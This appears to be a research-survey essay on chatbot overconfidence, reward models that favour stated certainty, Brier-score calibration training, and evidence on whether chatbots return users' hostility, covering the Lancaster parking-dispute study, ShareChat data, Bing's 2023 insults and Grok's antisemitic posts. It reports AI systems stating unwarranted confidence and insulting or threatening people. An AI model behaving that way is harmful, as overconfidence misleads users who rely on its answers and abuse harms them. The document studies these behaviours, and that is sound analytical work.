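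The same study included questions that lacked necessary context, as if a user had asked who won the final without saying which final. To answer, a model had to assume what was meant. The models got 52% of these answers wrong. They hedged 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated what they had assumed or mentioned the missing context first in only 27 of 471 answers.

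### What preference data rewards

Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets in which people or models had chosen between two texts. They found a bias against hedges, but not the preference for boosters that one would expect if human feedback shifts models towards them. Boosters were slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%), and so were hedges (5.02% to 4.47%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones.

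These are small differences, and raters may have had good reasons for them. If a hedged answer was more often wrong or vague, they may have rejected it for that. Small preferences can have large effects, however. Reward models usually learn from the rule that the chance of preferring one text to another is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 55% of the time. The reward model then needs a gap of only $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. By the formula for reinforcement learning, the plain version becomes $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times as probable relative to the hedged one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of 7.4, so a model that began by hedging half of its answers would end up hedging about 12% of them. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it would still hedge about 40%.

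Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model trained on these datasets. They paired questions about capital cities with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The gaps are far larger than the raters' preferences would suggest, but the reward model was scoring fragments without answers, which it was not trained to do.

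Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a better controlled test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each complete reply and added a line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so answer quality could not explain a preference. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy that stated more confidence, even when the dataset marked the reply as the worse of a pair. Preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so the models probably generalised this bias from other features of the text that raters liked.

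Post-training can make a chatbot sound more or less sure of itself, depending on what the raters and developers reward. OpenAI's GPT-4 report mentions that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make a model hedge excessively on harmless requests.

### Asking for a number

Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that models state before and after preference training. They asked two pairs of models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before preference training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

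Leng and colleagues report mixed results on whether preference training makes stated confidence less accurate, though they say that it does. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve tests. On maths word problems with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, while accuracy rose by almost the same amount, from 55% to 74%. This is what we would expect if both versions said they were nearly 100% sure of every answer and the trained version was right more often.

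The confidence that models state often varies little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of the explanation they had just given. It also cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who sounded anxious.

More recent models have the same problem on some tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano rate texts and give a confidence level for each rating. The calibration error was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano on edited headlines rated for humour, and 0.62 and 0.45 on texts rated for how dominant or in control they sound. People also disagree about these judgements, so the figures may not carry over to factual questions.

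Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy reduced the calibration errors to about 0.03 or less. This helps people judge how far to trust the ratings as a whole. It doesn't show that the model gives higher ratings to correct answers than to wrong ones, because replacing every rating with the average accuracy would also leave almost no calibration error.

### What readers make of it

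Readers take a chatbot's plain statements as confident even when it doesn't say it is certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an imaginary assistant's reply, and asked them to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was plain, and about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

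Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with Marvin and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. When Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, people made the right decision 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds and none afterwards. In the later rounds, those participants still made the right decision only 86% of the time, and they had also begun to rely on hedged answers slightly more often. A group that saw Marvin hedge five right answers recovered completely, to 98%. The groups were small, but the result suggests that early confident errors make people's decisions worse even after the errors stop.

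Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty its answers convey to readers. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for both.

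| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. People used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better, which explains some of the overestimate but not why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

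A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and had the models open with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". More confident wording strongly raised readers' estimates, as one would hope. Readers also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. The extra words did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A chatbot can therefore gain unearned trust by explaining itself at length, even if it never uses a booster.

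Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the opening matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where it did, and found that readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. This was a calculation on existing data, and no participant used a system that hedged reliably. Together with the Marvin experiment, the result suggests that people can use hedges well if the hedges are informative.

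### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train for this directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model reason, give an answer, and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards a right answer. The second, known as the Brier score, is a penalty that grows with the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome.

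Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it scores $1-0.4^2=0.84$ when the answer is right and $-0.6^2=-0.36$ when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

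In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right and stated confidence $q$ earns $p^2-(q-p)^2$ on average. The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest $p$ and stating $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model gains nothing by giving one.

A scoring rule is called proper if reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score. The next-token loss is also proper, which is why it tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, but it would be a poor substitute for the Brier score here. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest answer in the example would score $0.6+0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4$, or about −0.07. The model would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

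Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on those questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
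|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37 on the trained task, where it was wrong 37% of the time. On the other tasks, both figures were 46%. The two figures would match like this if the model stated 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). With the added term, the AUROC rose to 0.69 on the trained task and 0.68 on the others, and accuracy barely fell.

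The first row shows that the base model's stated confidence was poor before any reinforcement learning, so preference training can't be the whole reason why stated confidence is unreliable. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models were well calibrated on direct answers when they measured confidence by sampling. Next-token training seems to have produced good probabilities in these models without training them to express those probabilities in words.

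Most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained only on right answers had an error of 0.37 on the trained task, and still had an error of 0.34 when the researchers told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

The method still leaves a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks. When the model answered the same question several times, it sometimes gave contradictory answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. For the maths version, the researchers also tried training the model on example analyses of uncertainty beforehand, which improved calibration but cut accuracy on other tasks from about 51% to 44%.

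A model that states its confidence as a percentage also has to convey it in prose. Leng and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones, but they too worked with numerical scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) handles the wording as a separate step. It uses a list of hedging expressions, with the range of confidence each conveys as estimated by a group of language models, and has a model rewrite the answer with expressions that match its confidence level. Because the estimates come from models, the method works only to the extent that human readers take a word like "probably" to express the same degree of doubt as the models do.

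## Do chatbots answer hostility with hostility?

There is plenty of evidence that chatbots invent facts and state them without hedging. There is much less evidence that they return a user's insults, and many press reports about it go back to a single experiment. We should find out how often and where this happens before trying to explain it.

A chatbot mirrors hostility, in the sense that matters to users, if it answers a user more rudely because that user was rude. Other behaviour can look similar. A chatbot might write an insult because the user asked for one or because it is writing lines for a character in a quarrel. It might also be rude to a polite user.

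### Five quarrels over parking

In the experiment behind the headlines, the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*) took transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces, which someone present had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each point in an argument, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the people had said so far and asked it for the most plausible response by the next speaker. They then moved on to the next human turn in the recording, whatever ChatGPT had written. This let them compare what the people said with what ChatGPT proposed.

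They scored each turn for rudeness with a formula:

$$\text{score}=2C+W+P+L$$

$C$ is the number of stock insults and threats, such as "you are a" followed by a term of abuse, and $W$ is the number of rude or negative words. $P$ is 1 if the speaker addresses the target as "you". $L$ is the length of the turn, rescaled so that a turn of average length gets 0. Leaving length aside, "idiot" scores 3, because it is both a rude word and a stock insult, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5. Length can add a lot to the score. A passer-by who told a driver that her mouth was disgusting and that she ought to be ashamed scored 9.5, and 2.6 of those points came from using 24 words.

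The table gives the estimates from their statistical models.

| Measure | ChatGPT | People | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness score | 1.04 | 1.57 | 0.53 (0.08 to 0.97) |
| Rude words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Rudeness relative to the turn it answers | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 (−0.44 to 0.65) |
| Turns with indirect rudeness, such as sarcasm | 27% | 9% | 18 points |

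People were ruder overall and swore more than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was about three times as likely to be rude indirectly. When one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, the real reply was an obscenity, while ChatGPT's suggested reply mocked the first man as a "real tough guy".

The third row compares the rudeness of each turn with that of the turn it answers, and zero means the two are equally rude. Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that ChatGPT matched the other speaker's rudeness much as people did, but the interval is too wide to support this. ChatGPT answered the same human turns as the people did, and its replies scored about half a point lower, so the gap between ChatGPT and people on this measure should also be about half a point. The interval includes a difference of that size.

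The result that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT's rudeness rose by 0.08 points per turn during the disputes. That is about one point every 12 turns, and one point equals one extra rude word. As one dispute went on, ChatGPT wrote "you speccy little gobshite" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car". The text of the accepted manuscript gives the interval for this increase as 0.1 to 0.14, which excludes the estimate. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the text is probably missing a zero. With the appendix's interval, the rise could be as fast as one point in seven turns or as slow as one in a hundred.

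### Writing a quarrel and being in one

Nobody was rude to ChatGPT in any of the five disputes. ChatGPT had to predict what a particular person in a car park would say next, and an accurate prediction is often an insult. The experiment therefore measures how ChatGPT writes a quarrel between other people, not how it treats a user who insults it.

ChatGPT's own comments fit this reading. When Tantucci and Culpeper asked it after each reply to explain its choice, it discussed, as an analyst would, whether speaker C would escalate or justify himself. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of how it produced a reply, but in the published extracts ChatGPT never treats the insults as aimed at itself. It also sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the material was for an academic project and that they meant no harm.

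In several cases ChatGPT's line was ruder than what the person actually said. A woman who joined one argument said "Excuse me" and asked a man to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to get a grip. Tantucci and Culpeper find such cases especially concerning, though these lines could equally be wrong guesses about a stranger's manners.

Tantucci and Culpeper would dispute part of this. They write that they asked ChatGPT to respond to human turns by itself, not to reproduce a conversation. But the experiment is important even if ChatGPT was only writing dialogue. OpenAI trains its models to avoid abuse and threats, yet a transcript with a neutrally worded request was enough to produce both, so the training did not apply equally to every role.

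Another likely cause of the rise over time is that real disputes of this kind tend to get worse, as Culpeper and Tantucci had found in earlier work on the same recordings. ChatGPT's input included all the preceding turns, and a model that simply predicted the next line of a worsening quarrel would produce the same trend. Culpeper and Tantucci believe that prolonged hostility gradually overrode ChatGPT's safeguards, but their statistical model of the rise includes the turn number and not the rudeness of the human turn that ChatGPT was answering. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by presenting the late turns of a dispute without the early ones, or by keeping the insults at the same level for thirty turns.

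The scoring may also have made ChatGPT look more polite than it was. It gave no separate points for sarcasm, which ChatGPT used far more often than people did. Tantucci and Culpeper warn that indirect rudeness isn't necessarily milder than an open insult. In a small earlier study by Culpeper, people judged unconventional rudeness more harshly.

### How the finding travelled

Later descriptions of the paper left out most of these qualifications. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". But the experiment changed none of ChatGPT's parameters, so the model learned nothing in the usual sense, and nobody had wronged it. The OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes what ChatGPT can do "when exposed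 to sustained hostility in conversations", which most readers would take to mean conversations with ChatGPT.

Some reports were more careful. The headline of Blake's *ChatGPT can threaten to key your car and become increasingly abusive* (2026) added "if you prompt it just right". *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Euronews, 2026) mentioned that ChatGPT had been less rude than the people. It also included OpenAI's reply that the model was GPT-4o, which the company had since withdrawn.

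ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Λίγα με το ChatGPT γιατί ξέρει ποιος είσαι και πού... μένεις* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, included comments from two linguists not involved in the study. Marta Andersson of Uppsala University called it one of the most interesting studies of its kind, but added that it doesn't show that ChatGPT will turn rude simply because a user is aggressive. Dan McIntyre, who co-wrote an earlier paper on how ChatGPT recognises rudeness, was not sure that ChatGPT would produce such language outside the study's tightly defined conditions.

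### Toxic language in shared conversations

For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through share links. Two automatic detectors, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, scored the messages for toxicity, a broad category that includes insults, threats and obscenity. The researchers averaged the user's and the chatbot's scores separately for each conversation, then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across conversations. A correlation of 1 would mean that both averages ranked the conversations in the same order, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

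| Chatbot | Conversations | Correlation (Detoxify) | Correlation (OpenAI) | Toxic user messages (OpenAI) | Toxic replies (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 101,989 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 946 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 14,380 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Perplexity | 17,297 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies on every platform. The correlations are substantial, but they don't show that hostility from users caused hostility from chatbots, because the detectors respond to the content of a message, whoever it is aimed at. A conversation can add to the correlation without the user or the chatbot being rude to the other, such as when someone asks for an obscene joke and gets one, or pastes in an abusive email from a landlord and asks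 for a summary of the insults.

Such cases may make up most of what the detectors flag. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied 777,453 English conversations recorded in 2023 on websites where people try out and compare models. OpenAI's tool had flagged 3.65% of the users' messages, about seven in ten of them for sexual content. Zeng and colleagues also compiled a list of phrases that express hostility towards the assistant. They examined 223 messages that the tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that matched nothing on the list, and only 8% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others asked it for something toxic, such as a racist joke. Even among messages that were both flagged by the tool and matched by the list, only 35% were hostile to the assistant.

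People who test models on a comparison site probably ask for this more often than people who share ordinary chats, so the 8% may not hold in both datasets. But if the flags mark similar content in both, much of the correlation comes from chatbots writing what users asked for.

For the ChatGPT conversations, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with Detoxify was only 0.30, less than half the rank correlation. The Pearson correlation depends more heavily on the few conversations with high scores. Detoxify found a toxic message in just 12% of the conversations, so the rank correlation depends largely on how Detoxify ordered those in which both sides scored close to zero. In those conversations, the topic alone could raise both scores slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was smaller with OpenAI's tool (a Pearson correlation of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.63).

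The table is also a poor guide to which chatbot is rudest. Grok's replies were toxic more often than its users' messages were, but different chatbots attract different people. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the share of conversations in which the user engaged in harassment varied thirteenfold between models. Most of that variation was already present in the user's first message, before the model had replied.

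Averaging over a whole conversation also hides the order of events. A better test would be to find insults aimed at the chatbot and compare its replies just before and just after each one. Yan and colleagues have published their data, so someone could run this test.

### How often users are hostile

A chatbot can mirror hostility only when a user shows it, which seems to be rare. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.90% of users' messages mistreated the assistant. About half of the genuine cases that their phrase list caught were attempts to override the model's rules or press it for sexual content, so insults and threats were rarer still. The true rate could be much higher, though, because their methods miss some cases. They checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four that should have counted.

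*Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. This is compatible with a low rate of hostile messages because it counts people rather than messages. If every message had a 0.9% chance of being hostile, independently of the others, a third of users would have sent at least one hostile message by their 45th. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал), a Ukrainian report on the same research, says that the researchers analysed 8 million messages to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026 and found that angry outbursts got worse results than calm clarifications. This finding concerns the quality of the answers, not their tone.

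Zeng and colleagues also found that users were more likely to be hostile just after the assistant had apologised. This was true of 20 of the 23 models they compared, and the pattern remained when they left out refusals and conversations with attempts to override the model's rules. Assistants usually apologise when something has gone wrong, so the mistake may have angered the user more than the apology did. Models that apologised more often met less hostility after their replies, which supports this explanation. Either way, an assistant that apologises as its user grows angrier is not mirroring the user's hostility.

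### Chatbots that stayed calm

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had recently had a comment removed for toxicity to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. They worked with the moderators of seven communities, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4. About a fifth of the 553 conversations included hostility or trolling, with users cursing the chatbot, dismissing it or trying to make it break its rules. According to Foote and colleagues, the chatbots "never responded in anger or frustration".

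This comes closer than the parking study to a test of mirroring in ordinary use, although the conditions favoured polite replies. Foote and colleagues had written instructions for a patient helper, then played difficult users themselves and adjusted the instructions until the chatbots behaved well. The typical conversation had only three messages from each side, so rudeness that builds gradually would have had little time to appear. They also based their description of the chatbots' manner on a close reading of 150 conversations. If about 30 of those were hostile, the absence of angry replies is still compatible with chatbots replying angrily in up to about 10% of hostile conversations.

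The chatbots also affected how users behaved. In the first round, the chatbots opened by asking people why they had written the offending comment, and 29% of conversations turned hostile. In the second round, the chatbots were more casual and asked more general questions, and 11% did. Many users in the first round had found the chatbots condescending, so a chatbot can provoke people without being hostile itself.

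According to Tantucci and Culpeper's summary, Quan and Chen's *Human–computer pragmatics trialled* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 4.0 gave less engaged replies to impolite prompts than to polite ones, but did not become clearly impolite itself. This is a kind of matching, and some users might notice it, but a cooler reply is much milder than an insult.

Quarrels seldom escalate even when two models argue with each other. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) used five models to stage 3,110 two-model debates about Bangla slurs, each 16 turns long. Escalation averaged 1.04 on a scale that runs to 5, and only 0.48% of the debates, or about 15, ended without a resolution. The model cast as the aggressor backed down first in 87% of debates, and its opponent in 13%. As in the car park, the assigned role made a large difference. In 0.68% of the debates, however, a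 model introduced a slur that was not in the prompt.

### Bing and Grok

The best-known case of a chatbot being hostile to users is Microsoft's Bing. In the days after its launch in February 2023, users published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. Microsoft responded in a blog post on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company hadn't intended. It also said that the model at times tried to reflect the tone of users' questions, though this took so much prompting that most users wouldn't see it. Two days later, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

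Microsoft itself says that Bing mirrored users, but it published no figures, and some of the examples don't fit that explanation. In one widely shared exchange, a user asked when a new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and called the user rude, although the user had only corrected it about the date. The limit on conversation length doesn't settle whether Bing was mirroring users either, because Bing's own earlier messages were also part of the context. A shorter conversation gave it fewer of its own hostile messages to continue, as well as fewer of the user's.

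xAI's developers had instructed Grok to mirror the posts it answered. On 8 July 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X published antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back some old instructions. One was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. Others were to reply like a human and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

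If xAI's explanation is right, a few lines of instructions were enough to change how Grok behaved without any change to the model. But xAI had an interest in blaming the instructions rather than the model, and because several instructions were restored at once, nobody can tell how much the one about tone contributed. Much of what Grok wrote also agreed with the user and attacked third parties, so it was joining in more than retaliating.

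### How common is mirroring?

Nobody has published how often a current assistant answers its own user's insult with an insult, which would be the most useful figure. Foote and colleagues found no cases when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the role of a patient helper. Bing did it as a released product in early 2023, mostly in long conversations. The ShareChat conversations run to October 2025 and include newer models, but they can't be used to distinguish retaliation from toxic text that users requested. There is no good evidence either way for the leading models of late 2026.

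A model is much easier to make openly hostile when it is writing someone else's part in a quarrel or has been instructed to match the tone around it. Closely related OpenAI models threatened to damage a car when playing a role in a parking dispute in one study, and patiently advised people who swore at them when answering as assistants in another. The narrow next-token account predicts such a difference, because hostile replies are common in transcripts of parking disputes and rare in those of help desks. But the two studies differed in much more than the role, and neither included a base model, so they can't show whether the assistant's patience came from the training text or from post-training.

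## Why would a text predictor match the tone of a conversation?

Most documents keep the tone they start with. An angry letter stays angry, and a patient support reply usually follows another. A model can therefore lower its training loss by using the tone of the text so far to predict the next token. It could do this by copying patterns from the context, or by inferring what kind of person is speaking and continuing as that person would.

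### Copying from the context

Attention heads are the components that let a network use earlier tokens while it processes the current one. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a type they called induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Anya Petrov" and, a page later, "Anya" again. An earlier head has already added to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to locate the token that came after "Anya", which is "Petrov", and raises the probability that "Petrov" comes next. This works even on random strings, because the rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

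Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed early in the training of the models they studied, during the same short period when the models became much better at using their context. Their experiments showed that the heads caused much of this improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

If a user has typed "you useless machine" twice, a head of this kind makes "useless" more likely after the next "you", whoever is speaking. This could make the model echo the user's words, but copying alone cannot explain a sarcastic retort made of words the user never typed.

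### Inferring who is speaking

A text also contains evidence about its speakers, and a model that uses this evidence will predict their next lines better. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If each hostile exchange is $k$ times as likely when the next speaker is combative as when they are not, then after $n$ exchanges

$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\times k^n$$

Suppose 2% of speakers are combative (odds of 1 to 49) and $k$ is 3. After three hostile exchanges, the odds are 27 to 49, a probability of 36%. After four, they are 81 to 49, or 62%.

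| Hostile exchanges so far | Starting from 2% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.008% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 13 | nearly 100% | 61% |

The model then writes a mixture of what the possible speakers would say:

$$P(\text{rude reply})=\sum_c P(c\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{rude reply}\mid c,\text{context})$$

where $c$ runs over the kinds of speaker. If combative speakers answer rudely half the time and others 2% of the time, the chance of a rude reply rises from 3% at the start to 32% after four exchanges.

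The ratio of 3 is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Using it for every exchange also assumes that each one is equally strong evidence, but the tenth insult in a quarrel probably reveals less about a speaker than the first. The last row of the table therefore probably overstates the effect.

On this picture, post-training lowers the starting probability of a combative assistant. The model is trained on thousands of examples in which the assistant stays patient, so a few insults are no longer enough to make a combative reply likely. A very long quarrel might still be enough, which would fit Microsoft's remark that Bing's tone went wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions.

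The speaker's own replies are also evidence. If a combative speaker answers insults calmly a fifth as often as other people do, an insult followed by a calm reply multiplies the odds that the speaker is combative by 3 × 1/5, or 0.6. Four such exchanges lower the probability from 2% to about 0.3%. A chatbot that starts calmly therefore becomes more likely to stay calm, while a single rude reply makes another more likely. In the Lancaster parking study, the context contained the real speakers' angry lines, which made a combative speaker more probable.

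### Style matching in sixteen models

A model that only copies should resemble whatever came last, whereas a model that infers what a speaker is like should resemble the earlier lines of the person whose part it is writing. The best test so far concerns style rather than temper. Linguists call a speaker's shift towards the other speaker's style linguistic convergence. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) measured it in sixteen models: eight sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

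They took conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written for English learners. From the sixth turn on, a model replaced one of the two speakers, so each of its replies had a human counterpart in the same place. They then compared each reply with the turn before it. For length, the score was

$$1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two turns. A 10-word reply to a 30-word turn scores 0.5, and equal lengths score 1. The other measures were the use of function words (pronouns, articles, conjunctions and so on), the repetition of proper nouns, and the share of words that the previous speaker had not used. The table covers the 48 combinations of model and collection.

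| Feature | Model matched significantly more than a random line | Model matched significantly more than the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Reuse of the other speaker's words | 85% | 79% |

For function words, models matched more than people did in 10% to 56% of cases, depending on the type of word. Instruction-tuned models generally matched less than base models did. The exception was proper nouns, which the tuned models repeated from the previous turn more often than people did.

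Apart from the names, this is what the narrow next-token account predicts. Base models match the style of a conversation, often too closely, and post-training weakens this tendency. Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models overdo it because they are trained on whole documents, many by a single author, in which a consistent style is the best guess. They did not test this, but one could train a model only on transcripts with several speakers and see whether it converges less.

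Some of the apparent matching comes from how the experiment was set up and scored. Two turns counted as alike if both lacked a quantifier such as "some" or "many", so the largest base Llama could appear to match the previous speaker just because it used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not that speaker had used one. The experimenters also cut every reply off at 40 tokens, which limited how much a reply could differ in length from a short turn.

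They then compared each model's first reply with all five turns before it. On most features, people's turns resembled their own earlier turns more than the other speaker's, and the models' replies likewise resembled the earlier turns of the person they had replaced. Simply copying the latest words would not produce this pattern. With proper nouns, however, the overlap was much higher for the most recent turn, as copying would predict. The models seem to copy recent words on some features and continue the replaced person's style on others.

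### ChatGPT and its users

In that experiment the models completed other people's dialogues, as ChatGPT did in the parking study. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT, up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. The score for a feature, such as negation, is the chance that a reply has it when the previous message did, minus the chance that any reply has it. If ChatGPT used a negation in 60% of all replies but in 81% of replies to messages containing one, it would score 0.21. The table compares the English results with those for human dialogues.

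| Feature | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT | People in everyday dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (average) | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

In every language studied, ChatGPT converged on its users more than they converged on it. Its average convergence score was roughly two to three times theirs for function words and three to four times theirs for nouns. Users converged on ChatGPT much as people converge on each other.

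The noun figure probably overstates how closely style is matched, because an answer to a question about a contract should mention the contract, and a long answer has more room to do so than a short human reply. The negation figure is more relevant to tone, because complaints often contain negations ("that doesn't work"). But an apology ("I'm sorry that it didn't work") would raise the score just as a retort would.

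If evidence about the user's style built up over a conversation, convergence might grow from turn to turn. Blevins found no consistent growth. Of 32 trends, 10 were statistically significant, some upward and some downward. This is weak evidence against a gradual build-up, since two speakers' styles can draw closer while they keep responding to each other at a constant rate. All the replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after post-training, so the study can't show which stage of training produced the convergence.

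### Hostility in the training text

People can copy someone's pronouns without copying their temper, so next-token prediction explains mirrored hostility only if hostile messages draw hostile replies in the training text. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a Meta paper on training models with examples of what not to write, says that this is very common online and that dialogue models inherit it, but gives no figure.

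In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured a related habit, agreeing with offensive comments. They had crowd workers label 2,000 Reddit threads, about half of them chosen because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. People who replied agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. One likely reason is that people who dislike an offensive comment don't answer it, so the written record over-represents those who approve.

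The researchers also had two models write the next reply in each thread. One was GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the other was DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. GPT-3 wrote offensive replies in 389 threads and DialoGPT in 179, both fewer than people did.

DialoGPT's developers removed threads with offensive phrases before training. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained swear words or similar terms, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of the Reddit users'. Filtering the text changed the model's vocabulary, as the account predicts, but the model still tended to agree with offensive speakers. Agreeing with someone who attacks a third party is also different from insulting the person one is talking to. Baheti and colleagues found that the models' offensive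 replies targeted individuals more often than demographic groups, but "individuals" included public figures as well as other Reddit users.

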